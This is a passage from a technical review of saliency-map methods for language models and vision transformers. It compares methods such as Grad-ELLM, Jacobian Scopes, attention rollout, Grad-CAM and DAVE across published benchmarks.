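In a classifier trained for two classes, the contrast may make almost no difference. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) made relevance maps of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after training it on SST-2. The ordinary and contrastive maps selected nearly the same words, with an agreement of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that with only two classes, evidence for one is already evidence against the other. The way the classifier is trained supports this, since each step changes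 the weights of the two outputs by equal and opposite amounts, which leaves the two scores nearly opposite. The unembedding vectors of "Positive" and "Negative" need not be opposite, because a language model learns them from every context in which the words occur. The contrast therefore matters more for a prompted model than for a trained classifier, even when both sort reviews into the same two classes.

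Sentiment analysis also has an obvious alternative answer to use in a contrastive map. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used contrastive maps to study mistakes by small Qwen3 models in mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. They looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would lead the model back towards a correct response. They found a usable pair, with a clear gap between the two tokens' logits, in only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the task.

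### Instructions, templates and long answers

The input to a prompted model contains more than the review. The sentiment prompts in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) put an instruction before the review. Input to a chat model also has special markers around each message. For Llama, Huang and Chan added the marker that opens the assistant's reply, so that the next token would be the answer. In a saliency map, all these added tokens can take importance away from the review.

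Some of that importance is an artefact. Tan and colleagues found that the opening token and other special tokens often receive very large scores because attention heads place spare weight on them. They left these tokens out when scaling the colours of their maps. The opening token attends only to itself, so its vectors are the same for every prompt. Unlike a separator's vectors in BERT, they cannot store information about the review, so hiding the token hides none.

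The importance a map assigns to the instruction can be genuine. One of Tan and colleagues' prompts forbade commas, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters used one anyway. In that model's map, the word "commas" did not count against the mistake, but in the map of a model with 4 billion parameters, it did. The researchers added up the scores separately for the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer written so far. Across such failures, the instruction counted clearly towards the correct token only in the larger models.

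The same subtotals would be useful for sentiment. If the map explains the difference between the two labels, a large subtotal for the instruction suggests that its wording favours one of them. A map that shows only the review would not show this.

The order of the prompt also matters, because the vector at each word can include information only from that word and the words before it. In "not good", for example, the vector at "good" can include information from "not", but the vector at "not" can't include any from "good". An instruction placed before the review can therefore affect how the model processes every word of the review. An instruction placed after the review doesn't change the vectors at the review's positions, and can only affect what later positions take from them.

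A longer answer needs one map for each generated token, and each new token becomes an input to the next prediction. If the model writes "the reviewer calls the plot dull" before giving its label, the map for the label may highlight "dull" in the model's sentence instead of in the review. Log-probabilities are convenient because they add up over the tokens of an answer, and so do their gradients. Huang and Chan evaluated maps of longer texts at every fifth token and averaged the results. Tan and colleagues warn that explaining a single token may miss errors that build up over several steps of reasoning.

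### Combining the gradient with attention

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, resembles Grad-CAM. In each attention layer, the last position receives an output o, which is a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The method takes the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to o and scores token i as follows:

Hᵢ = ReLU(λᵢ × Σ_c (∂z/∂o_c) × vᵢ_c)

It then combines the scores from several layers. If λᵢ were the attention weight, each layer's score before the ReLU would be gradient times input, with the attention weights held constant and only what the last position collects directly included. When some of a word's information first moves to another position, that part of the score goes to the other position instead of the word.

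Grad-ELLM replaces the attention weight with the similarity between query and key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For similarities of 8, 4 and 0, the softmax gives weights of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003, but the rescaled values are 1, 0.5 and 0. The second token therefore counts half as much as the first, though it supplied only 2% of the mixture. Huang and Chan chose this to reveal tokens similar to the attended one, but the map no longer reflects the weights the model used. The ReLU also removes evidence against the answer. Because the method explains a single logit, a prompt word that raises the logits of both labels can rank high.

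To compare methods, Huang and Chan modified an existing pair of tests that treat a token's score as a probability. One test keeps each token with that probability, and the other removes it with that probability. If the map is faithful, the output should change very little in the first test and a great deal in the second. Both tests measure the change over the whole vocabulary.

The original tests favour maps with high average scores. On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept about 80 tokens on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores did better on the keeping test, 0.132 against 0.089, only because they kept more of the text.

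Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a map's scores to the same power, chosen so that the new scores average to a target value. For example, taking the square roots of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which raises the average from 0.37 to 0.53 and keeps the tokens in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve.

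They ran the corrected tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 2,000 examples each from IMDB and SST-2, and on three other datasets. Grad-ELLM had the best average on the removal test for both models, but no method was consistently best on the keeping test. The sentiment results are much weaker. In the removal test on SST-2, Grad-ELLM barely beat random scores for one model, 0.315 to 0.312. For the other model, random scores beat every method, scoring 0.466 to Grad-ELLM's 0.431. Either the maps are poor or the test cannot distinguish good maps from bad on such short sentences.

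Grad-ELLM's largest average lead also depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with unusually high values. Without BoolQ, raw attention would have had the better average on that model, at 0.57 against Grad-ELLM's 0.55. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers to combine separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures as in the comparison, which gives their method an advantage. Grad-ELLM's speed is a clearer benefit, as it took 0.32 seconds to map an IMDB review on Llama, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients.

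### From one logit to the whole distribution

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, turn the choice of target into a choice of direction. Let J_t be the matrix of derivatives of the final vector y with respect to the embedding of token t. The influence of the token on any direction v is:

influence: ‖vᵀ J_t‖

One backward pass gives the score for every token. If v is the unembedding vector of "Positive", each token's score, called Semantic Scope, is the norm of the plain gradient for the "Positive" logit.

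Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y would most alter the whole next-word distribution. In a sentiment prompt where only "Positive" and "Negative" have any probability, this direction is the difference between their unembedding vectors, so Fisher Scope ranks the words exactly as the contrastive gradient norm does. The user does not have to name the alternative, because the model's probabilities determine it. But if the model divides its probability between "Positive" and "positive", the map shows which words affect the capitalization rather than the sentiment.

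Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence. It sets v to the direction of y, so it measures how each token affects the length of y. Doubling y doubles every logit, which makes the distribution sharper. For two answers with logits of 1 and 0, the probability of the first rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on predicting the last word of a story passage or of an English translation from German, but not on sentiment. They then blanked the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that each saliency map ranked highest. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, blanking tokens chosen by the best of their three maps lowered the log-probability of the correct word significantly more than using the better of gradient times input and integrated gradients. The margins were often small. For the smallest Llama model on stories, the drops were 1.32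 and 1.28, compared with 0.26 for random removal. Comparing the best of three maps with the best of two also favored their maps.

Fisher and Temperature Scope usually matched or beat maps of the correct word's logit, although neither method requires knowing which word is correct. This is consistent with the example of "sentiment" and "superb", where the map of a single logit gives the most weight to a word that does not distinguish between the likely answers.

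Liu and colleagues found a weakness in integrated gradients when applied to these models. Gradients near an all-zero baseline were very large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, so they dominated the average along the path. In one example, this hid the influence of the word "Columbia", which Semantic Scope had identified as the main reason for predicting "liberal".

### Sending the answer's direction backwards

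*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts with the unembedding vector of the answer and sends it back through the network. It uses a linear approximation of each layer to convert the vector into the direction that would have the same effect one layer earlier. At the bottom, each token has its own direction, and the token's score is the dot product of that direction with the token's embedding.

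At an attention head, Layer-wise Target Propagation sends half of the signal to the value, a quarter to the query and a quarter to the key. In the feed-forward layers, it sends half to the gate and half to the content the gate multiplies. AttnLRP divides products in the same proportions, and Layer-wise Target Propagation borrows AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax. The two methods should therefore give very similar maps, but Jantsch and colleagues did not include AttnLRP in their comparison.

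The sentiment tests used 1,000 IMDB reviews of 200 to 500 characters. Words were blanked only in the review, not in the prompt. In the first test, the highest-ranked words were removed, and in the second, only those words were kept. For each test, the table gives the area under the curve for the probability of the correct answer, where 100 corresponds roughly to the original probability. The total is the second area minus the first.

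| Method | Removing (lower is better), Llama-3.1-8B | Keeping (higher is better), Llama-3.1-8B | Total, Llama-3.1-8B | Total, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 84.44 | 85.93 | 1.49 | −1.18 |
| Last layer's attention | 79.68 | 91.57 | 11.89 | 1.13 |
| Mean attention | 79.89 | 91.42 | 11.53 | 31.85 |
| Gradient times input | 82.65 | 84.34 | 1.69 | −18.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.29 | 92.41 | 11.12 | 15.89 |
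| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 69.34 | 99.51 | 30.17 | 26.32 |

The new method performs far better than the others on Llama 3.1, but on Llama 2 the mean of the attention weights outperforms it. The size of the lead is uncertain, because in a separate experiment with the same model, dataset and default settings, Jantsch and colleagues report a total of 38.26 instead of 30.17 and don't explain the difference.

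That second experiment varied how much of the signal went through each route. Sending the whole signal at each attention head through the values, which treats the attention weights as constants, lowered the total from 38.26 to 28.37. Sending none of the signal through the values lowered the total to 6.78. For this model and task, a good map needs to include how words affect attention, but most of the useful information is in the content that attention moves.

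Jantsch and colleagues explain the model's logits rather than its probabilities, because the gradients of a probability vanish when the model is confident. They acknowledge that explaining a single logit misses components that work by suppressing competing answers. With two labels, using the difference between their logits would solve both problems, but neither Jantsch and colleagues nor Huang and Chan did this in their sentiment tests.

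### Why the scores cannot be compared

Each of the 2026 methods did well in its own evaluation, but the evaluations differ in almost every respect.

| | Grad-ELLM | Jacobian Scopes | Layer-wise Target Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment data | IMDB and SST-2 | None | Short IMDB reviews |
| Output explained | One logit | One logit, the distribution or confidence | One logit |
| Tokens removed | At random, according to their scores | The top 5%, 10% and 20% | The top-ranked words of the review |
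| Effect measured | Change in the whole distribution | Log-probability of the correct word | Probability of the correct answer |

Tests of saliency maps often measure something other than the output being explained. Grad-ELLM, for instance, explains one logit, but its main test counts any change in the next-word distribution. A prompt word that makes the model answer with a label could therefore score well even if it gives no information about the review. Jantsch and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the prompt intact.

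Papers can use different formulas even for the same method. For gradient times input, Liu and colleagues take the norm of each token's products instead of their signed sum.

Two studies, one by Huang and Chan and the other by Jantsch and colleagues, come closest to a direct comparison because both tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDB. Besides using their corrected measure, Huang and Chan removed tokens in ranked order and recorded how often the answer flipped. Integrated gradients scored 0.169, below gradient times input at 0.193 and even random order at 0.177. In the removal test by Jantsch and colleagues, integrated gradients beat both gradient times input and random order. Differences in review length, prompt treatment and the effect measured could all contribute to this reversal.

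Both groups found that the last layer's attention identified words to remove better than either gradient method. In Huang and Chan's test, attention scored 0.257 and Grad-ELLM scored 0.215. When they put the ordinary softmax weights back into Grad-ELLM, its score rose to 0.252, so the rescaling that spreads importance over more tokens had made the ranking worse.

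## Do methods built for convolutional networks work on vision transformers?

A vision transformer classifies a photograph in much the same way as BERT classifies a review, with square patches of the image in place of words. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion run on it unchanged, and Grad-CAM needs only a small change. But a method that reliably finds the object on a convolutional network may do no better than chance on a transformer, depending on the kind of transformer.

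### Patches in place of pixels

ViT-B/16, the standard design, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches. Each patch has 16 by 16 pixels and so 768 colour values, which a single matrix W turns into the token's vector:

token vector = W × colour values + position embedding

The class token brings the number of tokens to 197. The network then works like BERT and computes the class scores from the class token.

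A convolutional network mixes distant parts of an image only gradually, because each filter covers a small neighbourhood. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) point out in *There is More to Attention* that attention in a vision transformer is global from the earliest layers. After a single layer, the vector at a patch's position can already hold information from anywhere in the image. Most convolutional classifiers also average the last feature maps, so every location contributes directly to the score, whereas in ViT-B/16 a patch can affect the score only through the class token.

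The patches also produce grid patterns in pixel-level maps. By the chain rule, the gradient for a patch's pixels is the gradient for its token multiplied by the transpose of W. Since every patch uses the same W and no two patches overlap, any pattern in W repeats in each patch, and the brightness can jump between patches. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) names the patch embedding and attention as sources of such grids. A map with one score per patch has no repeated pattern inside the patches, but it cannot show anything smaller than 16 pixels.

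### Grad-CAM on a grid of tokens

To apply Grad-CAM, a program leaves out the class token and arranges the other 196 vectors in their original 14 by 14 grid. The first entries of these vectors form one feature map, the second entries form another, and so on. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a convolutional network.

However, the program cannot use the last layer's output, because every gradient there except the class token's is zero, as in BERT, and the map would be blank. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) uses the normalisation step at the start of the last layer, where the patch tokens can still affect the class token through the final attention step. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) uses the class token's attention weights in the last layer as the feature maps. Both papers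 call the result Grad-CAM, but their maps contain different things, and they reach opposite conclusions about Grad-CAM.

Averaging the gradients is also riskier in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network with average pooling, where the gradients are all equal. Suppose the class token attends to one patch with weight 0.9 and another with weight 0.1, both patches have the value 2, and the class score is the weighted sum. With the attention weights held constant, the gradients are 0.9 and 0.1, so the patches contribute 1.8 and 0.2 to the class score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and gives each patch a score of 1.

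### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers into one map. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed it for text, but it soon became common for images. For each layer, the method averages the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix A, then mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection:

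Â = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I

It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

The class token's row of the product is the saliency map.

In an example network with two layers, the position of patch 1 attends only to patch 2 in the first layer, and the class token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the class token attends only to the position of patch 1. Using the last layer's weights alone would assign all the importance to patch 1. Rollout assigns 0.25 to each patch and 0.5 to the class token, because some of the information at patch 1's position came from patch 2.

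Attention rollout treats every layer as a weighted average. It ignores the feed-forward networks and the content that attention moves, and it fixes the residual connection's share at half, although the true share depends on the sizes of the vectors. Rollout gives the same map for every class, as do the attention weights it combines.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that chose between singular and plural verbs. Rollout's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking each word, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, they compared the maps with gradients instead and found correlations of only 0.13 and 0.09. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still favours rollout as the most direct readout of how a vision transformer routes information.

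Chefer and colleagues made the map depend on the class. They use a form of relevance propagation to calculate the relevance R of every attention weight, and backpropagation to calculate the gradient G of the class's output with respect to the same weight. Their replacement for Â is:

Ā = I + mean over heads of max(G × R, 0)

The method multiplies the gradient and relevance entry by entry, then multiplies the layers' matrices as in rollout. If more attention to a patch would lower the score for "dog", the gradient is negative. When the relevance is positive, the product is also negative, and taking the maximum with zero means the patch gets nothing from that head. The final map therefore cannot show evidence against a class.

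The comparison used saliency maps for ViT-B/16. One test measured the overlap between each map and the object's outline in 4,276 annotated photographs. The other tests blanked pixels in ranked order and measured the area under the accuracy curve. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Overlap with outline (higher is better) | Most relevant pixels first (lower is better) | Least relevant pixels first (higher is better) |
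|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 46.4 | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Rollout | 55.4 | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.8 | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 62.0 | 17.0 | 54.2 |

Gradient-weighted relevance is best throughout, though its lead over rollout in the last column is small. Tracing importance through all the layers was not the main reason for its better results, since the overlap was still 59.9 when Chefer and colleagues used only the last layer. In photographs with two objects, their method produced a different map for each class, which rollout could not do.

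### Bright spots in the background

Attention maps of many vision transformers have bright spots in places such as an empty sky. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that the tokens at these spots have vectors about ten times as long as the others. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels, these tokens made up about 2% of the total. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and mostly in patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

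To find out what the long vectors contained, the researchers trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers predicted a patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from an abnormal one. On a set of aircraft photographs, however, they identified the class with 79.1% accuracy from a single abnormal token and 17.1% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network discards the contents of uninformative patches and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

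A bright spot over the sky in a saliency map can therefore correctly show where the class token collected its information, even though that information came from elsewhere in the image. The last layer's attention weights and a Grad-CAM map of a late layer show only where the information was stored. A gradient with respect to the pixels traces it back to its source.

Darcet and colleagues removed the spots by retraining models with registers, which are extra tokens that the network can use for storage and discards at the end. The abnormal tokens disappeared from all three kinds of model they tested. An algorithm that uses the model's features to find objects improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on DINOv2, but dropped from 38.8% to 37.1% on OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions.

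Retraining a large model is expensive, so Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the mechanism behind the long vectors. In one version of OpenCLIP, these vectors appeared after the feed-forward network of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently high values. The researchers added an empty token to the trained model, copied the highest values of a small set of such neurons to it, and set those neurons to zero everywhere else, which moved the spots out of the image. Setting the neurons to zero without the extra token lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs this storage.

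The extra token raised the overlap between OpenCLIP's attention maps and object outlines from 34.7% to 40.0%, but lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels from 76.0% to 74.2%. The overlap hardly changed on DINOv2. Jiang and colleagues also moved the long vectors onto misleading text in photographs, such as the wrong name written on an object. This reduced how often the text fooled the model from 50.5% to 7.5%, which supports the view that a patch loses its own contents when the model uses it for storage.

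Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed much of the original account but found that it does not hold for every model. They found that long vectors also occur in small models. In one version of DINOv2, a patch with very high attention had a vector of normal length, so checking vector lengths will not find every distorted spot. In Swin and PVT, which have no class token, the long vectors store different kinds of information, and those in PVT were less useful than ordinary ones for identifying the image's class.

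### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues made the broadest comparison between the two kinds of network. They applied 13 methods to the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines, and always explained the class that the network predicted. The eight networks were:

- ResNet-50, a convolutional network.
- ViT-B/16, the only network in the comparison with a class token.
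- Swin-B, which limits attention to small windows.
- PVT-v2, which shortens the list of positions that each token can attend to.
- MaxViT-S, which combines local attention with attention over a sparse grid spanning the image.
- MobileViT-v2, a mixture of convolution and attention.
- EfficientViT in two sizes, B1 and B2, which use linear attention. This replaces the softmax with a cheaper calculation that builds one summary of all positions for every token to use.

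Several of the methods are related to ones already described. VarGrad computes the variance of SmoothGrad's noisy gradients instead of their mean. Grad-CAM++ gives each cell its own weight when it combines the gradients. LIME hides groups of pixels at random and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

The first test checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a rectangle drawn around the object. These rectangles are large, so a randomly chosen pixel falls inside about 61% of the time. The table shows the success rates for eight of the methods on five networks.

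| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
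| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The plain gradient falls almost to chance on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM still works well on ViT-B/16 but falls below chance on EfficientViT-B2, and Grad-CAM++ fails on both models. MobileViT-v2, which keeps many convolutions, behaves more like ResNet-50, with every method scoring 0.88 or above.

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network and compared each pair of rankings. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. A developer therefore can't predict much about how a method will do on a transformer from how well it did on ResNet-50.

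Attention rollout scored 0.64 on ViT-B/16, and AttnLRP scored 0.83. Neither method has scores for the other designs, because rollout needs a class token and the available AttnLRP software has no rules for the kinds of attention those designs use.

### Exact outlines instead of rectangles

A success rate of 1.00 is limited evidence because the test uses only one pixel in each map. The second test measures the share of the map's total importance that lies inside the object's exact outline. A uniform map would score 0.18. Nishankar and colleagues ran this test for six of the gradient and Grad-CAM methods, five of which appear here.

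| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

No method puts more than 60% of its importance on the object. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, but Grad-CAM is still well ahead of every pixel-level method on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance largely came from the rectangles, which is too strong a claim for these three transformers.

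The second test also penalizes pixel-level maps. Faint values across the whole photograph lower a map's score even if its brightest pixels are all on the object. Grad-CAM avoids much of this penalty because its ReLU sets much of the background to zero. The researchers took the absolute values of every map before scoring it, so signed methods such as integrated gradients lost the distinction between evidence for and against the class.

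### Why the methods fail

EfficientViT produces a 7 by 7 grid of features, the same size as Swin's, so Grad-CAM can still produce a map. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the poor Grad-CAM maps to linear attention, which gives every cell access to the whole image. Across 20 photographs, feature strength varied about half as much from cell to cell in EfficientViT as in Swin (0.29 against 0.56). When features are this even, Grad-CAM's weighted sum can peak far from the object. Occlusion and SmoothGrad find the object on EfficientViT-B2 about 90% of the time, so the network does use the object, which supports the view that the fault lies in the Grad-CAM map.

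Their account of Grad-CAM++ is more mathematical. The method's weight for each cell is a fraction:

weight = s / (2s + t)

Here s is the second derivative of the class score with respect to the cell, and t combines the score's third derivative with the feature values of all the cells. If s is 0.1 and t is −0.19, then 2s + t is 0.01 and the weight is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. If t changes slightly to −0.21, the weight becomes −10. Nishankar and colleagues argue that t is more likely to cancel 2s when every token interacts with every other.

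They tested this by adding slight noise to 100 photographs and measuring how much the maps changed. On Swin-B and PVT-v2, where attention is more limited, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were equally stable. On ViT-B/16, the median change was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, with a change of 523 on the worst photograph. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ gave no usable map for 78 of the 100 photographs. These results fit the explanation but are indirect evidence about the fraction itself.

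Another failure was VarGrad's extreme instability on Swin-B. They hypothesize that noise pushes tokens across the edges of the attention windows. This explanation is less convincing, because a patch's window depends only on its position, which noise does not change. They also note that a few extreme photographs dominate the average.

Noise probably causes much of the plain gradient's problem on ViT-B/16, since SmoothGrad's averaging raises the success rate from 0.65 to 0.85. Rollout was the most stable method on that model, but its maps were nearly flat, so they had little detail that could change when the image did.

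### How far the comparison reaches

The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size could account for some of the differences between designs. Only one network has a class token, and both networks with linear attention belong to the same family. The researchers ran the methods that use random noise with only one seed. The software also affected the results, since plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 had an average instability of 1.94 in the main experiment but 0.27 when the researchers repeated the measurement with their own code.

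Most of the evidence also concerns how well the maps locate the object. A map that misses the object may still be faithful to the model, as with the classifier that recognises trains by their tracks. The study included two tests of faithfulness, but neither showed a statistically reliable difference between the methods.

Chefer and colleagues found that Grad-CAM performed worse than rollout on ViT-B/16, but Nishankar and colleagues found that it performed much better. Different tests may explain part of this disagreement. The choice between attention weights and token vectors as feature maps may also contribute. Anyone publishing a Grad-CAM map of a transformer should therefore state which layer they used and which of these two quantities served as the feature maps.

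### Filtering attention and averaging gradients

Ayyar and colleagues try to sharpen rollout with a statistical filter. They multiply each head's attention weights through the layers separately instead of averaging the heads. They then keep only the values that exceed the head's mean by a chosen number of standard deviations, and add up the filtered heads. A second version first multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which makes the map specific to a class.

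The maps were tested on a vision transformer that sorts photographs of Mexican buildings into four classes. In a deletion test, where lower is better, rollout scored 0.345, rollout with a filter 0.323, and rollout with both the filter and the gradient 0.282. An older method that weights rollout by the gradient without filtering scored 0.296, so the gradient accounts for most of the improvement. The correlation with where people looked rose from 0.410 for rollout to 0.489 for the version with both.

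The filter also has a theoretical weakness. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next. Renumbering the heads, along with their weights, could change this map without changing the network's output.

DAVE, the method of Wróbel and colleagues, starts from gradient times input. It treats attention weights, normalisation and activation gates as constants, much as Ali and colleagues did for text, to remove a part of the gradient that can be large and erratic. DAVE then rotates the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction, adds noise, computes a map and rotates the map back. It repeats this 50 times and averages the maps. Because the patch grid stays fixed while the object turns, averaging largely removes the marks of the grid and keeps the object.

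### Which pixels are enough?

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, ask a different question from the other methods. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the network's output when everything else changes. It starts with an adjustable mask over the image. Wherever the mask is low, the program replaces the pixels with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. It then adjusts the mask to minimise:

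loss = squared change in the output + 2 × mask budget

The budget controls how much of the original image can remain visible. The same procedure works for both convolutional networks and transformers, because it needs only gradients with respect to the mask.

The table combines two experiments on ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III, a transformer of the same size trained differently. The first two columns come from Wróbel and colleagues and show how well each map located the right object in the Grid Pointing Game. The last two come from Trędowicz and colleagues, who kept the top 10% of pixels, filled in the rest with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, and recorded the probability of the original class. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

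| Method | Pointing, ViT-B/16 | Pointing, DeiT-III | Top 10% kept, ViT-B/16 | Top 10% kept, DeiT-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 31.5 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 31.7 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 55.0 | 52.3 | 30.8 | – |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 50.6 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 65.8 | 56.4 | 58.9 |
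| SEAMS | – | – | 74.2 | 76.3 |

Integrated gradients is poor at locating the object but good at selecting useful pixels, while gradient-weighted relevance locates the object well but selects useful pixels poorly. DAVE does well on both, though its lead over AttnLRP on ViT-B/16 is small. Wróbel and colleagues also measured the share of importance inside the rectangle around the object. On that test, gradient-weighted relevance beat DAVE on ViT-B/16, 80.8% to 78.6%.

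SEAMS has an advantage in the last two columns because it searches for pixels that preserve the output, which is almost what the test measures. It is slow, at about 49 seconds per image, but a search with a tenth of the steps took 4.9 seconds and scored higher on ViT-B/16, at 79.6%. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so the mask ranks fewer of the pixels that the test keeps.

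SEAMS was also run on a smaller vision transformer and on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network. Masks from repeated searches on the same network with different random seeds had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Masks from the two different networks had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.33, although both sets preserved the output about equally well. The two networks apparently rely on different pixels from the same photograph. A method that highlights different regions on a convolutional network and a transformer may therefore still be working on both. A developer can check by covering each region and measuring the change in both networks' scores.

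## On text and time series, how much does the architecture change the map?

On synthetic time series, the choice of architecture affects the quality of a saliency map more than the choice of method. Architecture also matters on text, but the ranking of architectures changes from one dataset to the next. Giving several networks the same data does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the networks may also differ in size, pretraining and how well they learned the task. The 2026 image benchmark had similar limits.

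### A CNN, an LSTM and BERT on the same text

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared a convolutional network with max-pooling, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT. Each model learned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, and of tweets, which averaged about 20. Each also learned natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Human annotators had marked the words that justified the correct label.

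The researchers measured five properties of each saliency method:

- Agreement with people: how highly the map ranks the words that the annotators marked.
- Faithfulness: how fast the model's F1 score falls when words disappear in the order of the map.
- Confidence indication: how well the difference between the maps for different classes predicts the model's confidence.
- Rationale consistency: whether two copies of a network that process a text similarly also have similar maps for it. The copies had different random starting weights, and some had no training.
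- Dataset consistency: whether two texts that one network processes similarly also have similar maps.

They rescaled the measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. The table gives the averages for the plain gradient, with the result for a random map in brackets. The norm of the gradient gives each word one score.

| Model | Reviews | Tweets | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.796 (0.468) | 0.631 (0.384) | 0.875 (0.209) |
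| LSTM | 0.583 (0.343) | 0.704 (0.225) | 0.800 (0.166) |
| BERT | 0.687 (0.517) | 0.696 (0.185) | 0.781 (0.201) |

The CNN ranks first on reviews and inference but last on tweets. On reviews, BERT scores higher than the LSTM, but its lead over a random map is only 0.170, compared with 0.240 for the LSTM, so their order depends on whether we compare scores or leads.

The averages may not be comparable between architectures, because Atanasova and colleagues do not state whether they used a single scale for all three models. If each model had its own scale, a score of 0.7 would only show how a method compares with others on the same model.

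Rationale consistency, one of the five measures, also gives a strange result for the CNN on reviews. A random map contains no information about the network, so its rationale consistency should be near zero, as it was for the LSTM and BERT. For the CNN it was 0.426, compared with 0.583 for the plain gradient, so most of the CNN's apparent consistency does not come from the saliency method.

### An LSTM that had barely learned the task

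On tweets, the three models had similar F1 scores: 0.781 for BERT, 0.730 for the CNN and 0.727 for the LSTM. On reviews, BERT reached 0.856 and the CNN 0.773, but the LSTM reached only 0.567. Atanasova and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reviews.

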